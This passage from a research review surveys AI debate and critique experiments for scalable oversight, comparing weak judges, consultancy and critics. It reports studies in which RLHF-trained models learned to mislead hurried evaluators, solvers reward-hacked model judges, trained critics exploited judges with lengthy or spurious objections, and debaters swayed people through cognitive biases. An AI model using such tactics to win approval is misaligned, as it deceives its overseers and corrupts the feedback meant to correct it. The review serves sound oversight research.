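| The model alone, reasoning first, best of 20 attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| A person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

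People using the model closed about 55% of the gap to the experts on the exam questions and about 63% of the gap to unhurried readers on the stories. On average, the model helped people who lacked knowledge almost as much as people who lacked time. Defenders of long-document tests could take this as evidence that a method that works on one gap tends to work on the other.

However, participants used the model differently on the two tasks. For questions about a story, they asked the model for a quotation and looked it up, or searched the text for a distinctive term the model had mentioned, such as "radium gun". For exam questions, they had nothing to look up, so they checked whether the model contradicted itself. They asked whether each possible answer was true or false, and cleared the conversation before asking about the next. They cleared it twice per exam question on average, but only about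 once in every ten story questions.

Cross-examination exposes a model that makes up its answers as it goes, but not one that lies consistently or has learned a false fact and repeats it every time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept confident false claims because they knew too little about the subject to check them.

The participants' confidence also suggests that the exam answers were harder to check. Calibration error measures the gap, in percentage points, between people's stated confidence and their accuracy. With the model's help, this error fell from 17 to 7 on the reading questions but rose from 6 to 12 on the exam questions. When the four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 88% of the time on the reading questions and 81% on the exam questions.

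For people using the model, voting also helped less on the exam questions, adding fewer than 3 points to their accuracy, compared with about 9 on the reading questions. Without the model, voting added about 9 points on the exam questions and 1 on the reading questions. A plausible explanation is that people working alone know different things, so they can outvote one another's mistakes, but people who rely on the same model accept the same false claims. With only four participants and 100 questions in each condition, these differences could also be due to chance.

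The set-up favored the participants in two ways. The researchers revealed the right answer after each question, so participants could learn which strategies worked, though their accuracy rose by less than a point between the first and second halves. The model was also meant to help them, and the researchers had not told it to defend wrong answers.

### Nine collections of questions, with and without a hidden text

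Kenton and colleagues tested many more questions by using models instead of people as judges. They took 128 questions from each of nine collections and gave the judge two possible answers to each. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, did the arguing. Three of the judges were weaker models. Gemma 7B was the weakest, and GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were roughly equal. The fourth judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

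In three of the collections, including QuALITY, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In five others, the judge and the debaters saw the same material. These covered exam questions, school mathematics, formal logic, popular misconceptions and very difficult science questions (GPQA). GPQA also appears in the first group, where the debaters had an article that explained the answer. The same questions can therefore test either a lack of information or a lack of skill, depending on what the researchers give the debaters.

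The last collection had questions with images, which both the judge and the debaters could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model used that could process images, so it served as both judge and debater, which left no gap in skill between them. Debate made no significant difference on these questions.

The table compares the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone, without the article if there was one:

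| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no disadvantage when nothing was hidden. Kenton and colleagues therefore give most weight to GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and conclude that debate helped slightly or not at all in that setting. GPT-3.5's result is not strong evidence on its own, because even if debate made no difference to any of the four judges, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05, assuming the comparisons were independent.

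When nothing is hidden, the judge starts with a better chance of being right, and a debater can contribute only reasoning, which the judge may not be able to assess. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate when the article was hidden, but they found no clear pattern when the judge could read it. They suggest that judges without the article depend more on what the debaters tell them.

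Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy was easy to beat, because the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. When nothing was hidden from the judge, a judge who ignored the consultant and answered alone would have done about as well as a judge in a debate.

These results may underestimate debate. Developers train models to answer questions directly, so weighing two opposed arguments may be unfamiliar to them, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that a little training in judging could help. They also prompted the debaters without training them, whereas the theory of debate concerns debaters that have learned from the judge's verdicts.

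### When the adviser chooses which answer to defend

A model in real use normally gives the answer it thinks is right. Kenton and colleagues studied this case by selecting the consultancies in which the consultant happened to defend the answer it would have chosen. They call this open consultancy. In open debate, one debater defends the answer it would have chosen and the other defends the alternative. The model's own choice was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions and 84% of those with nothing hidden.

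In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they accepted right answers slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

This matters even if overall accuracy is no better. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the model is right 84% of the time. In open consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of both its right and its wrong answers. In open debate, the judge accepts 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones.

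| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall accuracy | 77% | 75% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 84% | 89% |

The judge in open consultancy is more accurate than the judge in open debate, but the answers it accepts are no more reliable than the ones the model started with. If a developer rewards the model for accepted answers, the judge's approval will reinforce the model's mistakes as readily as its correct answers. The judge in open debate filters out some of the mistakes.

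On the hidden-text questions, Kenton and colleagues found higher accuracy in open consultancy than in open debate. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might therefore choose open consultancy, even though it amplifies the model's errors.

Judges did worse when a consultant in open consultancy chose the wrong answer itself than when researchers had assigned the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a question that misleads a strong model is probably harder than average. These are also the questions on which a weaker supervisor most needs help.

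### A critic that gives the judge something to check

Elasky and colleagues tested a form of debate that is closer to checking real work. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, states whether it agrees and why. Neither model has to argue against its own assessment. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is right. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

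The experiments used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule behind some example grids and apply it to a new one. Software could mark the solutions to both. The judge was scored by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge recognises right solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

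| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solved alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73.7% and 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
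| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

When the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, it did better in consultancy, so the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points. They regard 7.3 as the more reliable estimate.

Elasky and colleagues use two conditions to explain why debate helped some pairs and not others. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objection rather than just summarise it. Both conditions held in the three pairs that benefited from debate, and neither held in the other two.

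The second part is clearest with gpt-oss. In a sample of its correct verdicts without a critic, the judge had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%. The judges in the three successful pairs checked about as often with a critic as without one, or more often.

The judge can check a solution because a good critic can point to something specific, such as an input that makes a program fail or a grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule. The judge might not have found that input alone, but can trace what the program does with it. Such evidence plays much the same role as a verified quotation from a story. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight by itself, but a critic made it considerably better at judging solutions.

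This is some of the best evidence for the reply that a weaker judge can recognise an error it could not have found. It applies most clearly to errors that come with a concrete demonstration. If a program prints 7 where the problem requires 8, a judge with no feel for programming can see that something is wrong. A radiologist who points out a ragged edge on an X-ray can't give a layman an equivalent demonstration. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will also help with work such as experimental design, but say that their experiments don't show this.

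The gap may also be partly one of effort, because a judge that could make thousands of attempts might find some of the failing inputs without help.

Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that telling a weak judge to think harder isn't enough if the judge can't check arguments correctly. When they asked judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, accuracy usually stayed the same or fell. They suspect that weak judges followed their own poor reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

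### The critic's ability as a ceiling

Elasky and colleagues also gave the same Qwen transcripts to a stronger judge, as capable as the debaters. It scored 0.805 in consultancy, compared with 0.692 for the weaker judge, and 0.837 in debate, compared with 0.833. The gain from debate shrank from 14 points to about 3.

In all three successful pairs, judges who saw the critic's view scored within 3 points of the critic. Debate thus seems to have raised the judges only to about the critic's level. This is still useful when the critic is honest and more capable than the judge, as these critics apparently were. But a judge who simply copied the critic would have scored just as well. The transcripts suggest that the judges did check the critic's view. A test with deceptive critics would show how much protection this checking gives.

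Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. A second consultant who wrote and defended another solution didn't help either, and made the judge significantly worse in one of the two pairs tested. Extra argument doesn't seem to help a judge much unless it includes an independent check.

In the three successful pairs, debate reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. Accepting wrong solutions is the more harmful error in training, because rewarding them teaches the model to produce more of them, whereas rejecting a correct solution mainly wastes an example.

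Five pairs are little evidence for a general condition. Elasky and colleagues call theirs a well-supported hypothesis, "not a law established at scale". Ranking the five pairs on an unrelated quantity would, by chance, put the three successful pairs on top one time in ten. The successful pairs were also the most capable overall. The two parts of the condition always held or failed together, so the experiment cannot show whether a good critic would help a judge who doesn't check, or whether a mediocre critic would help a judge who does.

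### What happened with human judges

Carro and colleagues had people and models judge debates about science and technology. They chose ten developments, including quantum computers, supersonic aircraft and mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds.

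One pair of statements concerned US policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. According to the true statement, the United States banned such flights and so restricted an existing market, whereas in the false one it funded exploratory research and then gave up because the idea wasn't viable. The debater with the true statement pointed out that the British-French jet Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, but the other insisted that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. The researchers had asked judges not to look anything up, but a judge who remembered Concorde could settle the matter.

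The study had 507 human judges across five experiments. The main result comes from the 92 who judged one debate each, without discussing it with anyone. They were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Accuracy among the 80 people who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change.

An accuracy of 57.6% is not much better than tossing a coin, and with 92 people the margin of error is about 10 points either way. Some of the rise from 41.3% may not reflect better judgment, because accuracy would have risen to about 50% if the debates had merely confused everyone into guessing.

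How people changed their minds is better evidence. The percentages imply the following numbers:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right after | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right before, wrong after | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

If judges had guessed afresh, those who started out right and those who started out wrong would have switched equally often. In the debates, those who started out wrong were about three times as likely to switch. In the consultancies, both groups switched at about the same rate, as one would expect if judges tended to follow a consultant who defended the false statement half the time. The consultancies raised average confidence by 16 points, compared with 10 for the debates, without improving accuracy.

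This supports debate as a way to correct people's beliefs, but it doesn't firmly establish that debate is better than consultancy. The two groups started 10 points apart, and the 9-point difference in their final scores could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues got higher accuracy when they combined the verdicts of three people who had seen the same debate and gave more weight to confident verdicts. The accuracy of these groups rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

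The experiment mostly tested whether debate can make up for missing knowledge. Anyone with a search engine could have found out in a few minutes whether Concorde carried passengers in 1976. Many of the questions are therefore closer to those in hidden-text experiments than they first appear. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty came from specialised content, not from long chains of reasoning, and that no specialists had checked the statements. The programs and puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used are a better test of missing skill, but all the judges were models.

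### Models as stand-ins for people

The model judges in Carro and colleagues' study benefited much less consistently from the debates:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% (not significant) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% (not significant) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% (not significant) |
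| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% (not significant) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The larger models probably knew most of the answers from their training data, so they had little to gain from reading the debates. Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, was right nearly three quarters of the time without the debates but did no better than chance after reading them, perhaps because it couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones.

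To make the models more like uninformed people, the researchers told some of them to hold a false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. People who really held such beliefs improved from 20% to 44% after a debate. Among the models told to hold them, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from about 4% to 20%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8%. The models, however, were told both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if they met strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues note that some of the results may therefore show how models handle conflicting instructions, not how they revise beliefs.

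Models were better stand-ins for human judges when the researchers hid the text. In Khan and colleagues' experiment on QuALITY, debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both people and models, compared with seeing only the question and answers. Hiding a story gives every judge much the same handicap. When nothing is hidden, the handicap depends on each judge's knowledge and skills, and a small language model differs greatly from a person in both. It may have memorised the record output of a fusion reactor but be unable to follow an argument that most adults would find easy.

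Model-only experiments on competence gaps are a poor guide to how much debate would help people, because they could overestimate or underestimate the benefit. Kenton and colleagues might have found larger benefits with human judges, who are used to hearing both sides of a dispute. Elasky and colleagues might have found smaller ones, since few people would patiently trace a program through a failing input hundreds of times. The same caution applies to weak-to-strong generalization, which imitates the gap by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one.

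Model judges are still useful for comparing methods cheaply and finding ones that fail. Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to language models, a scale that would be impossible with human judges. But a method that succeeds with model judges needs to be tested successfully with people before anyone relies on it for human oversight.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

All the scores so far measure whether the judge reached the right verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that researchers have paid much less attention to whether a judge who rejects a flawed solution has found the flaw. Suppose the layman rejects the thirty-page proof because page four looks suspiciously short. He gets full marks because the proof is invalid, even though he did not find the error on page nineteen.

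With two possible verdicts, luck accounts for many correct answers. If a judge finds the real reason in a share k of cases and tosses a coin in the rest, accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1.

In this simple model, a judge with 75% accuracy understands half the cases, and one with 57.6% accuracy, like the people in the debates about science, understands about 15%. Real judges also use clues, such as which side sounds more confident, that are better than guessing but fall short of understanding. Recchia and colleagues worry that such clues will stop working on harder problems. Researchers could not foresee this from a test that records only verdicts.

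They therefore assembled five collections of solutions in which specialists had identified the errors, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. For 191 difficult science questions, specialists, most of them with doctorates, reviewed or rewrote false solutions so that the solutions might fool a non-expert who could search the internet. The specialists also recorded the step at which each solution first goes wrong. A judge would have to name that step, or explain the error, to show that the verdict rested on the real flaw.

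In the programming collection, GPT-4 wrote arguments about whether each of 648 programs worked. Among the arguments that reached the right verdict, programmers found problems in 323, almost exactly half. A judge could therefore follow one of these arguments to the right verdict and still come away believing something false about the program. Because the researchers told GPT-4 which side to argue in many cases, the result doesn't mean that a model deciding freely would be right for bad reasons half the time.

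Final answers can be misleading too. In the mathematics collection, the researchers had a model insert errors into correct solutions. Of the 95 flawed solutions they kept, 4 still reached the right answer, so a judge who checked only the answer would have approved them.

Elasky and colleagues partly address the concern by reviewing transcripts to see how judges reached their verdicts. They found that judges sometimes rejected a correct program by citing an input on which they wrongly claimed it failed, often after making an arithmetic mistake. If the program had been wrong for some other reason, the same false objection would have counted as a success.

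None of the studies of human judges described here tested whether people could name the error. The evidence for the reply is therefore incomplete, because the reply depends on people recognising a particular error when someone explains it to them. If they can, correct verdicts should become more common, but that could also happen because judges trust the more fluent or more confident debater.

### Someone always had the answers

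In all of these studies, researchers could check the answers against exam keys, published facts or software tests. The competence gaps were therefore relative to the judges and not to everyone, and researchers could always tell when a method had failed.

This assurance weakens quickly as questions get harder. Recchia and colleagues collected 319 multiple-choice medical questions, most of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly. Two clinicians answered each question. They could search the internet and typically spent about half an hour. Each clinician agreed with the official answer on only 51% to 59% of the questions they took, and on 97 questions neither clinician agreed with it.

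Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether these 97 questions were simply hard, had wrong official answers, or reflected differences between British and American medical practice. They marked the questions as unreliable and left them out of their main results. This is sensible if the aim is a trustworthy ground truth, but it removes the questions on which experts disagree, much as the debate experiments on QuALITY left out disputed interpretations.

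The same difficulty limits Elasky and colleagues' advice that developers check in advance whether the critic recognises right solutions better than the judge does. This check requires a set of solutions that have already been marked accurately. Software can mark contest programs, but marking answers to the medical questions would take many hours of clinicians' time and leave nearly a third of the answers in doubt. When no person can mark the solutions, developers would have to measure the critic on easier problems and assume that its advantage carries over.

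## What happens when the model is rewarded for convincing the checker

A critic's advantage on easier problems may also disappear once developers train on the judge's verdicts. In most debate experiments, researchers prompt the models and record the verdicts without training on them. When developers use the same judge in training, they reward the model for whatever the judge approves, including errors the judge misses.

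### Four grades of opposition

A model can be wrong even when nothing pushes it to mislead the judge. These honest mistakes vary in how easy they are to notice. The studies by Bowman and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues both tested honest mistakes, because the chat assistant in the first was meant to help its users, and the proposer and critic in the second each argued for their own assessment.

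Researchers can also create an opponent by telling a model to defend a wrong answer. The debate experiments on QuALITY, the 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, and the science debates run by Carro and colleagues all did this. The danger from such an opponent depends on its skill, and GPT-4 was rather bad at defending wrong answers.

Trained opposition arises when a model learns from the judge's verdicts, because training makes the errors that the judge approves more common, even if nobody asks the model to mislead. The 2021 novel summariser is technically an example, since Wu and colleagues trained it on raters' comparisons. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, researchers assigned models sides to argue and trained them on verdicts. Judges were more accurate with debaters trained to win, but the researchers found no such relationship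 for lone consultants trained to persuade.

Finally, a model might have hidden aims of its own and behave well or badly depending on which serves them. None of these studies tested a judge against such a model.

Assigned opposition, trained opposition and hidden aims all produce what researchers call an adversarial model, meaning one disposed to get wrong answers past the judge. The four grades are not strictly ordered by difficulty, because a skilled person told to mislead may be harder to catch than a lightly trained model.

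### Critiques of summaries written to mislead

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compared honest mistakes with flaws planted on assignment. Hired labellers saw a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words and a summary of one aspect of it, and listed every flaw they could find in the summary. Some also saw eight criticisms written by a model. The summaries came from the same model, from a person doing the task honestly, or from that person deliberately planting a hard-to-detect flaw.

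Labellers found 27% of the planted flaws without help and 45% with it. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference is probably real. The people who had planted the flaws also judged whether the labellers' other criticisms were valid. They accepted 73% of the criticisms made without help and 71% of those made with it, so the help did not noticeably lower their quality.

Help from the model improved detection about as much as adding a second unaided labeller would. If two unaided labellers each missed 73% of planted flaws, independently of each other, at least one of them would find a given flaw 47% of the time (1 − 0.73²). Even with the model's help, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

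The critic probably made up for the labellers' inattention more than for a lack of skill. It had learned by imitating criticisms from the same pool of labellers, and Saunders and colleagues describe this as using models to make those labellers more careful. Casper and colleagues cite this work when discussing raters with unlimited time. The researchers had told the labellers to read only as much of the passage as they needed, which makes it more likely that some of them stopped early. The task took people ten minutes at most, and Saunders and colleagues warn that the benefit may not carry over to harder work.

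The researchers also measured whether a model can detect flaws that it does not state. The model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers compared two ways of picking the better one. The first used the model's estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the second, the model criticized each answer, and a person judged whether the criticism was valid and how serious the flaw was. If the estimates lead to better choices than the criticisms do, the model is apparently responding to something its criticisms leave out.

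The estimates picked better answers than the criticisms did for summaries and a logic task, but the criticisms did better for addition and questions from a reading exam. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same size as the models became more capable, although their criticisms improved.

This gap matters because the judge can use only what the critic puts into words. A cooperative critic could detect a bad summary but be unable to give the judge a reason to reject it. Unstated flaws are only part of the gap, though. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise a careless labeller's writing style and mark the summary down without identifying any particular error.

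These models had learned only by imitation and had received no reward for winning the labellers' approval. Saunders and colleagues called for concrete examples in which training exploits people's systematic errors and produces a model that misleads them.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Two years later, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provided such examples in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave small language models ordinary RLHF training and measured how well people could check the models' answers before and after.

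In one task, which used QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story or article and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the full text but only three minutes to decide which answer was right, and reading the whole text would have taken perhaps fifteen. In the other task, the model wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each program, and they could write and run tests. A program counted as correct if it passed the official tests, about 34 per problem.

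The evaluators' verdicts did not train the models. Wen and colleagues instead tried three cheaper substitutes for human judgement:

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers approved | Verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Ratings of arguments about QuALITY questions | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories | People's general preferences between chatbot replies | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
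| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The column for wrong answers approved covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the rise. Evaluators' overall approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the models' accuracy barely increased. A developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that the models had improved.

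The evaluators don't seem to have become lazier. They used the full three minutes on the stories before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it (558 seconds, up from 540). Most evaluators made more errors after the training (71% to 90% of them, depending on the task and reward).

A(b), the judge's accuracy in the time available, fell from 57.1% to 41.5% in the first row, which is worse than chance when there are two possible answers. But accuracy with unlimited time, A(∞), should have stayed high, because a patient reader could still find the right answer in the text. Training therefore widened an effort gap without changing anyone's skill. However, the readers who established the right answers never saw the model's arguments, and a patient reader who did see them might occasionally be misled too.

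### Exploiting a judge without intending to

A model can learn to convince a judge without intending to deceive or having any concept of a judge. In a made-up example, a model gives two kinds of wrong answer, and a hurried judge approves 20% of the clumsy ones and 70% of the polished ones. At first, 70% of wrong answers are clumsy, so the judge approves 35% of wrong answers overall. Each round of training then makes each kind more common in proportion to how often the judge approves it. After two rounds, 84% of wrong answers are polished, and the judge approves 62% of all wrong answers despite being as careful as before.

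Real training also rewards right answers, but a model can give more of them only if it can work them out, and improving their arguments was apparently easier for these models. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

On programming tasks, the reward closely reproduced how people judged programs. In a pilot, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's, and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness.

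This weakens the critics' complaint that models in long-document tests are not trying to hide anything. Researchers can use ordinary texts to test a hurried reader against a model rewarded for convincing that reader, and still measure how much worse the reader's judgments become. Checking 250 answers properly takes only about 63 hours, at 15 minutes per text.

### Replacing the judge with a better one

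Training with a stronger judge may not solve this problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared model judges that reason before giving a score with judges that do not. Models trained with the reasoning judges scored well with a separate "gold-standard" judge, also a language model, but they did so by learning to write what the paper calls adversarial outputs. These outputs also scored highly on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark graded by language models.

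This is another case of trained opposition, but this time the second judge did not expose it. It resembles Yudkowsky's worry about testing a model with people who are harder to fool. A high score from a judge not used in training is reassuring only if that judge does not share the first judge's weaknesses.

### Training a critic against the solver

Developers could instead keep the weak judge and train an opponent to help it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this approach at Google DeepMind, using competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model does the judging that people do in RLHF. Zachary Kenton also led the 2024 comparison of debate on nine collections of questions, with a different team.

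The model in training was similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained and solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The model in training began slightly below that accuracy and soon exceeded it.

In ordinary training, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In debate training, a copy of the model criticised the solution before the judge voted, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers trained a single model in both roles and used the known answers only to measure the results.

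To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient between its verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FN are the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. The result is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it.

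Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are right. At first, the judge accepts 63 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones, so the correlation between its verdicts and correctness is 0.61. Later, it accepts 68 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones. The solver's average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.92, but the correlation falls to 0.29 and the solver is no better at mathematics.

Those numbers are invented, but ordinary training followed the same pattern. The reward kept rising while the judge's correlation with the truth fell steadily, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the correlation held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher:

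| Training method | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Rewarded for the known answer | 77.3% |

The critic thus recovered about 45% of the gap between ordinary training and training on the known answers. The difference was about 2 points. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

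They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers who know the answers can watch for the peak and stop there, but those who don't may keep training while the reward rises and the model gets worse. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, point out that much of the behaviour people care about can't be checked automatically. Tests can show that a program works, for instance, but not that other programmers will find it easy to maintain.

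Another experiment suggests why judges are so vulnerable. When the researchers trained the model on only a fifth of the problems, its ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical ability did. They suggest that a judge tends to make the same kinds of error on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, learning to mislead the judge on a few problems could affect the model's behaviour on all of them.

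Kenton and colleagues also had the solver number its steps and keep each one short, so that the judge could check small pieces. Performance peaked lower than with ordinary training and then declined faster. This is slight evidence against the idea that splitting up reasoning protects a weak judge, but the researchers suspect that the format interfered with the mathematics.

### Critics that exploit the judge too

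Rewarding a critic for winning can train it to work against the judge. In early experiments, the critic's responses kept getting longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a word limit. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The researchers think a critic will probably exploit the judge without such restrictions.

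Word limits that stop a dishonest critic from overwhelming the judge can also stop an honest one from explaining a subtle error, because a judge who doesn't understand the subject may need more than 150 words of explanation. The layman with the thirty-page proof, for example, would need to learn what a mathematical limit is before he could follow an objection about moving one inside an integral.

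The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to errors that mattered, but this didn't keep it honest. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. Later it rarely did, and it made the same sort of objections as a critic told to look for evidence against every solution.

In another test, the researchers used the known answers to reward the critic for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, whether or not the solution was right. The critic learned this only slowly, although the same kind of model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for that directly. Saunders and colleagues found that a model can detect flaws it doesn't state, and here a model that could learn to recognise the correct verdict had trouble getting a judge to accept it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts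 may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too hard to persuade.

They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic now swayed it easily, often with false objections. Letting the solver answer the critic raised the solver's accuracy nearly to the level reached with the stronger judge and a critic alone. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they did no training, so neither side had learned to exploit the judge.

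Wells, Velja and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026, also with mathematics problems and a weaker model as judge. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference in results partly to the problems, most of which Wells and colleagues' model could already solve before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting the length of its reasoning.

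Easy problems could plausibly make a critic worse. If 95% of solutions are right and the judge is accurate, a critic can win only 5% of the time by telling the truth, and must raise false objections to win more often. But the two studies may disagree less than their main results suggest, because the critic in Kenton and colleagues' early experiments also exploited the judge.

### Rhetoric and human judges

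Both studies used models as judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether persuasive style can also sway people who read both sides of a debate. Language models debated four detective stories with known culprits, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate without having read the story.

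In most of the debates, Liu and colleagues told one side to use a style aimed at a known weakness in human judgement, such as a preference for long arguments or technical language. Sometimes this was the side accusing the culprit and sometimes the other. The styles shifted verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four styles tested ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

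A shift of that size could matter in training. If judges would otherwise be right 60% of the time, manipulation by the wrong side would lower their accuracy to about 51%, and they would hardly be able to tell truth from falsehood.

To make each manipulated debate, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to respond to the manipulation. A real opponent could have pointed out that a long argument added no evidence. They also kept only debates in which the manipulation had moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none away from it. The average effect of such tactics may therefore be smaller than the one they measured. The study also cannot show what training would produce, because the researchers told the model which tactics to use. A model trained on human verdicts could find more effective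 ones.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each story used only one speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others, and the culprit may have been easier to spot in one pair. The gap may therefore not reflect a bias from speaking order, although it is much larger than the effect of any of the manipulated biases.

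Among judges of manipulated debates, 30% correctly identified the manipulated side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things. Training people to look for evidence might therefore help, though careful readers may have been more likely to cite it in the first place.

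### Models with aims of their own

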